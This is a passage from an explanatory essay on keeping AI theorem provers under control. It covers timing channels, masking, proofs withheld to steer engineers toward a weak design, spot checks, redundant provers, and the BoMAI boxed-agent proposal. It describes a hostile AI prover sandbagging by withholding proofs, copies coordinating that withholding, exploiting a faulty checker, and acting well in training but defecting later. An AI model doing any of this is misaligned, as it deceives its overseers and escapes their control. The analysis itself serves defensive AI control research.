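|---|---|---|
| Whether a provable theorem gets proved | 2 | 1 bit |
| Whether it gets proved, and at which of 1,024 distinguishable times the verdict arrives | 2,048 | 11 bits |
| Which one of 16 provable specifications gets proved | 16 | 4 bits |
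| Which of the 16 get proved, in any combination | 65,536 | 16 bits |

The figure of 11 bits applies only if the prover can report either success or failure at any of the 1,024 times. If it reports every failure at the deadline, there are 1,025 possible outcomes, or slightly more than 10 bits.

Operators can remove the information in the timing by having the machine always run for a fixed number of computing steps, even if the prover finds a proof early, and release the verdict at a time set in advance. Lampson called this technique masking. The fixed number of steps also fixes the bill for processor time, which could otherwise reveal how long the search took.

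Masking reduces performance in ordinary computing. Slides from Purdue University summarise a 1975 paper by Steven Lipner, who considered giving each program a virtual clock that depends only on the program's own activity. He concluded that closing covert channels seemed to reduce performance by an unreasonable amount. For a prover, the main drawbacks are delay and unused computing time, since a proof found in ten minutes might have to be held for a week.

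If a week is too long to wait, the utility can release successful verdicts once a day and report failure only at the end of the week. The eight possible outcomes, success on one of seven days or failure, carry at most 3 bits. With a single release time, restricting what the prover knows gives no further protection against timing signals, and the prover can send only one bit, by withholding a proof.

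### Withheld proofs

A one-bit answer is too short to carry a persuasive message, but it can still affect a decision. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, an analysis of AIs that only answer questions, suggests limiting them to "yes", "no" and "undetermined" to slow manipulation, but warns that an AI could still steer human development through the content of its answers.

Suppose the utility's engineers have designed 16 controllers and will build whichever one the prover verifies. All 16 meet the specification, but one has a dangerous weakness that the specification doesn't cover. If the prover is equally likely to verify any of them, the utility builds the weak controller one time in 16. A hostile prover that recognises the weak controller can withhold proofs for the other 15, so that the utility builds the weak one every time, even though the prover wrote no part of it.

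This influence can build up over a project. Suppose the engineers make ten design decisions in turn, each between two provable alternatives, and keep whichever one the prover verifies. The prover can then select any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 final designs by failing to prove one alternative each time. Wiping its state between theorems makes it harder for the prover to follow a plan that depends on earlier results. But the same network can still fail on the same kind of design every time without any memory of earlier theorems.

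Lampson observed that a program that performs badly gives the customer wrong outputs as evidence, whereas leaked data usually leaves no sign. A prover that withholds a proof doesn't produce a wrong output either. It returns "not proved", as an honest prover does when a theorem is false, too hard or impossible to settle from the axioms.

No general method can calculate how long an honest search should take. If a program could compute an upper limit on the length of the shortest proof of any provable statement, it could determine whether any statement is provable by trying every string up to that limit. Results going back to Church and Turing in the 1930s show that no program can determine this for all statements of arithmetic or set theory.

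Success rates reveal only frequent withholding. Suppose an honest prover solves 60% of the engineers' theorems, and a hostile one withholds one in every hundred proofs it finds, which lowers its rate to 59.4%. The standard error of a rate measured on n theorems is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / n).

n has to be about 27,000 for the difference to reach two standard errors. The engineers would also have to know that an honest prover's rate was 60%. They could never use such figures to detect a prover that withholds only one important proof.

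Spot checks are more useful. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* recommends giving the AI questions that people could answer themselves with enough time, and waiting until the AI has answered before choosing which answers to check. Engineers could similarly pick some of a prover's failures at random and use other tools to search much harder for those proofs. If they often found short proofs of the kind the prover usually finds, they would have reason to be suspicious. They could also mix in theorems they had already proved. A prover that recognised these could behave well on them, but restricting what it knows about the world makes them harder to recognise.

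The best practical remedy is to use several independent provers. The checker rejects false proofs, so one prover that delivers a proof is enough, even if the others withhold theirs. If three provers each fail on 40% of theorems and their failures are unrelated, all three fail on only 0.4³ = 6.4%. In practice, the share will be higher because some theorems are hard for every prover.

Hostile provers might also withhold the same proofs. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* argues that AIs that can't communicate will struggle to lie successfully, because they would all have to think of the same lie. Withholding is easier to coordinate, since the provers have to agree only on which theorems to leave unproved. Copies of one model might manage this without contact, as commenters on Christiano's scheme feared, so the provers should have different origins. Restricting what the provers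 know also helps, because it makes them less likely to work out each other's aims.

The Oracle AI analysis generally considers restricting an AI's inputs less useful than resetting it after each run or hiding its real surroundings behind virtual machines, because people can't measure how much their questions reveal. It makes an exception for "certain closed situations", and proving a theorem in pure algebra is probably one.

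Keeping the prover ignorant of the world is particularly useful against withheld answers, because neither the checker nor a fixed release time stops the prover from withholding them. The limits are the same as for the choice among valid controllers. A restricted prover can't pick out the weak design if the weakness depends on where the hospital is, but it can if the grid's equations reveal the weakness.

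### An agent with no reason to affect the outside world

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, propose limiting what an AI has reason to do instead of what it knows. Their design, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its answers on a screen and enters its rewards. It works in episodes of m steps. When the operator opens the door, the episode ends and any remaining rewards in it are zero.

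If r(i, j) is the reward at step j of episode i, BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise the expected value of

r(i, j) + r(i, j + 1) + … + r(i, m − 1),

the rewards left in the current episode. Nothing it does can affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then all of these rewards are settled. Power outside the room is therefore useless to it, even if it knows everything about the world. Cohen and colleagues expect an advanced agent to infer that there is an outside world without ever observing it, so their argument doesn't rely on keeping it ignorant.

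BoMAI also has to believe that outside events can't affect its rewards. It might suspect that its true reward is a number in the computer's memory, which someone could change after the door opens. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into having it changed. To prevent this, Cohen and colleagues make the agent favour models of the world that use little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A model that uses ℓ memory cells for this gets a prior weight proportional to βˡ, where β is between 0 and 1. They assume that an accurate model needs more cells if it also tracks how the agent's actions affect its rewards through the outside world. Given this assumption, they prove that the probability of the agent eventually using only harmless models approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

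The proof concerns the agent's behavior in the long run, and Cohen and colleagues have only informal arguments about how it behaves before then. The algorithm also needs far too much computation to run. The room would be difficult to build because their proposal puts the operator in a glass box inside two concrete boxes, with near-vacuums between the layers, shielding against radio waves, and explosives that go off if air leaks in. They also consider whether the operator could signal by blocking neutrinos, but a human body stops only about one every few years.

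The design would be simpler for a prover because a proof checker could give the rewards, leaving no operator to deceive or blackmail. Cohen and colleagues allow automated rewards for simple tasks. Each theorem would be one episode, with a reward of 1 for a proof accepted before the deadline. A prover that cared only about this reward would have no reason to withhold a proof it had found, but it would still have a reason to exploit a faulty checker or obtain more computing time, since either could bring a reward within the episode.

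Developers can reward a neural network separately for each theorem, but it may still develop other aims. A network with long-term aims might deliver every proof it found during training and withhold an important one later. To do that, it would have to recognise which theorems were important. Restricting what it knows about the world makes this harder whatever its aims are, particularly if the theorems in training and in use look alike.
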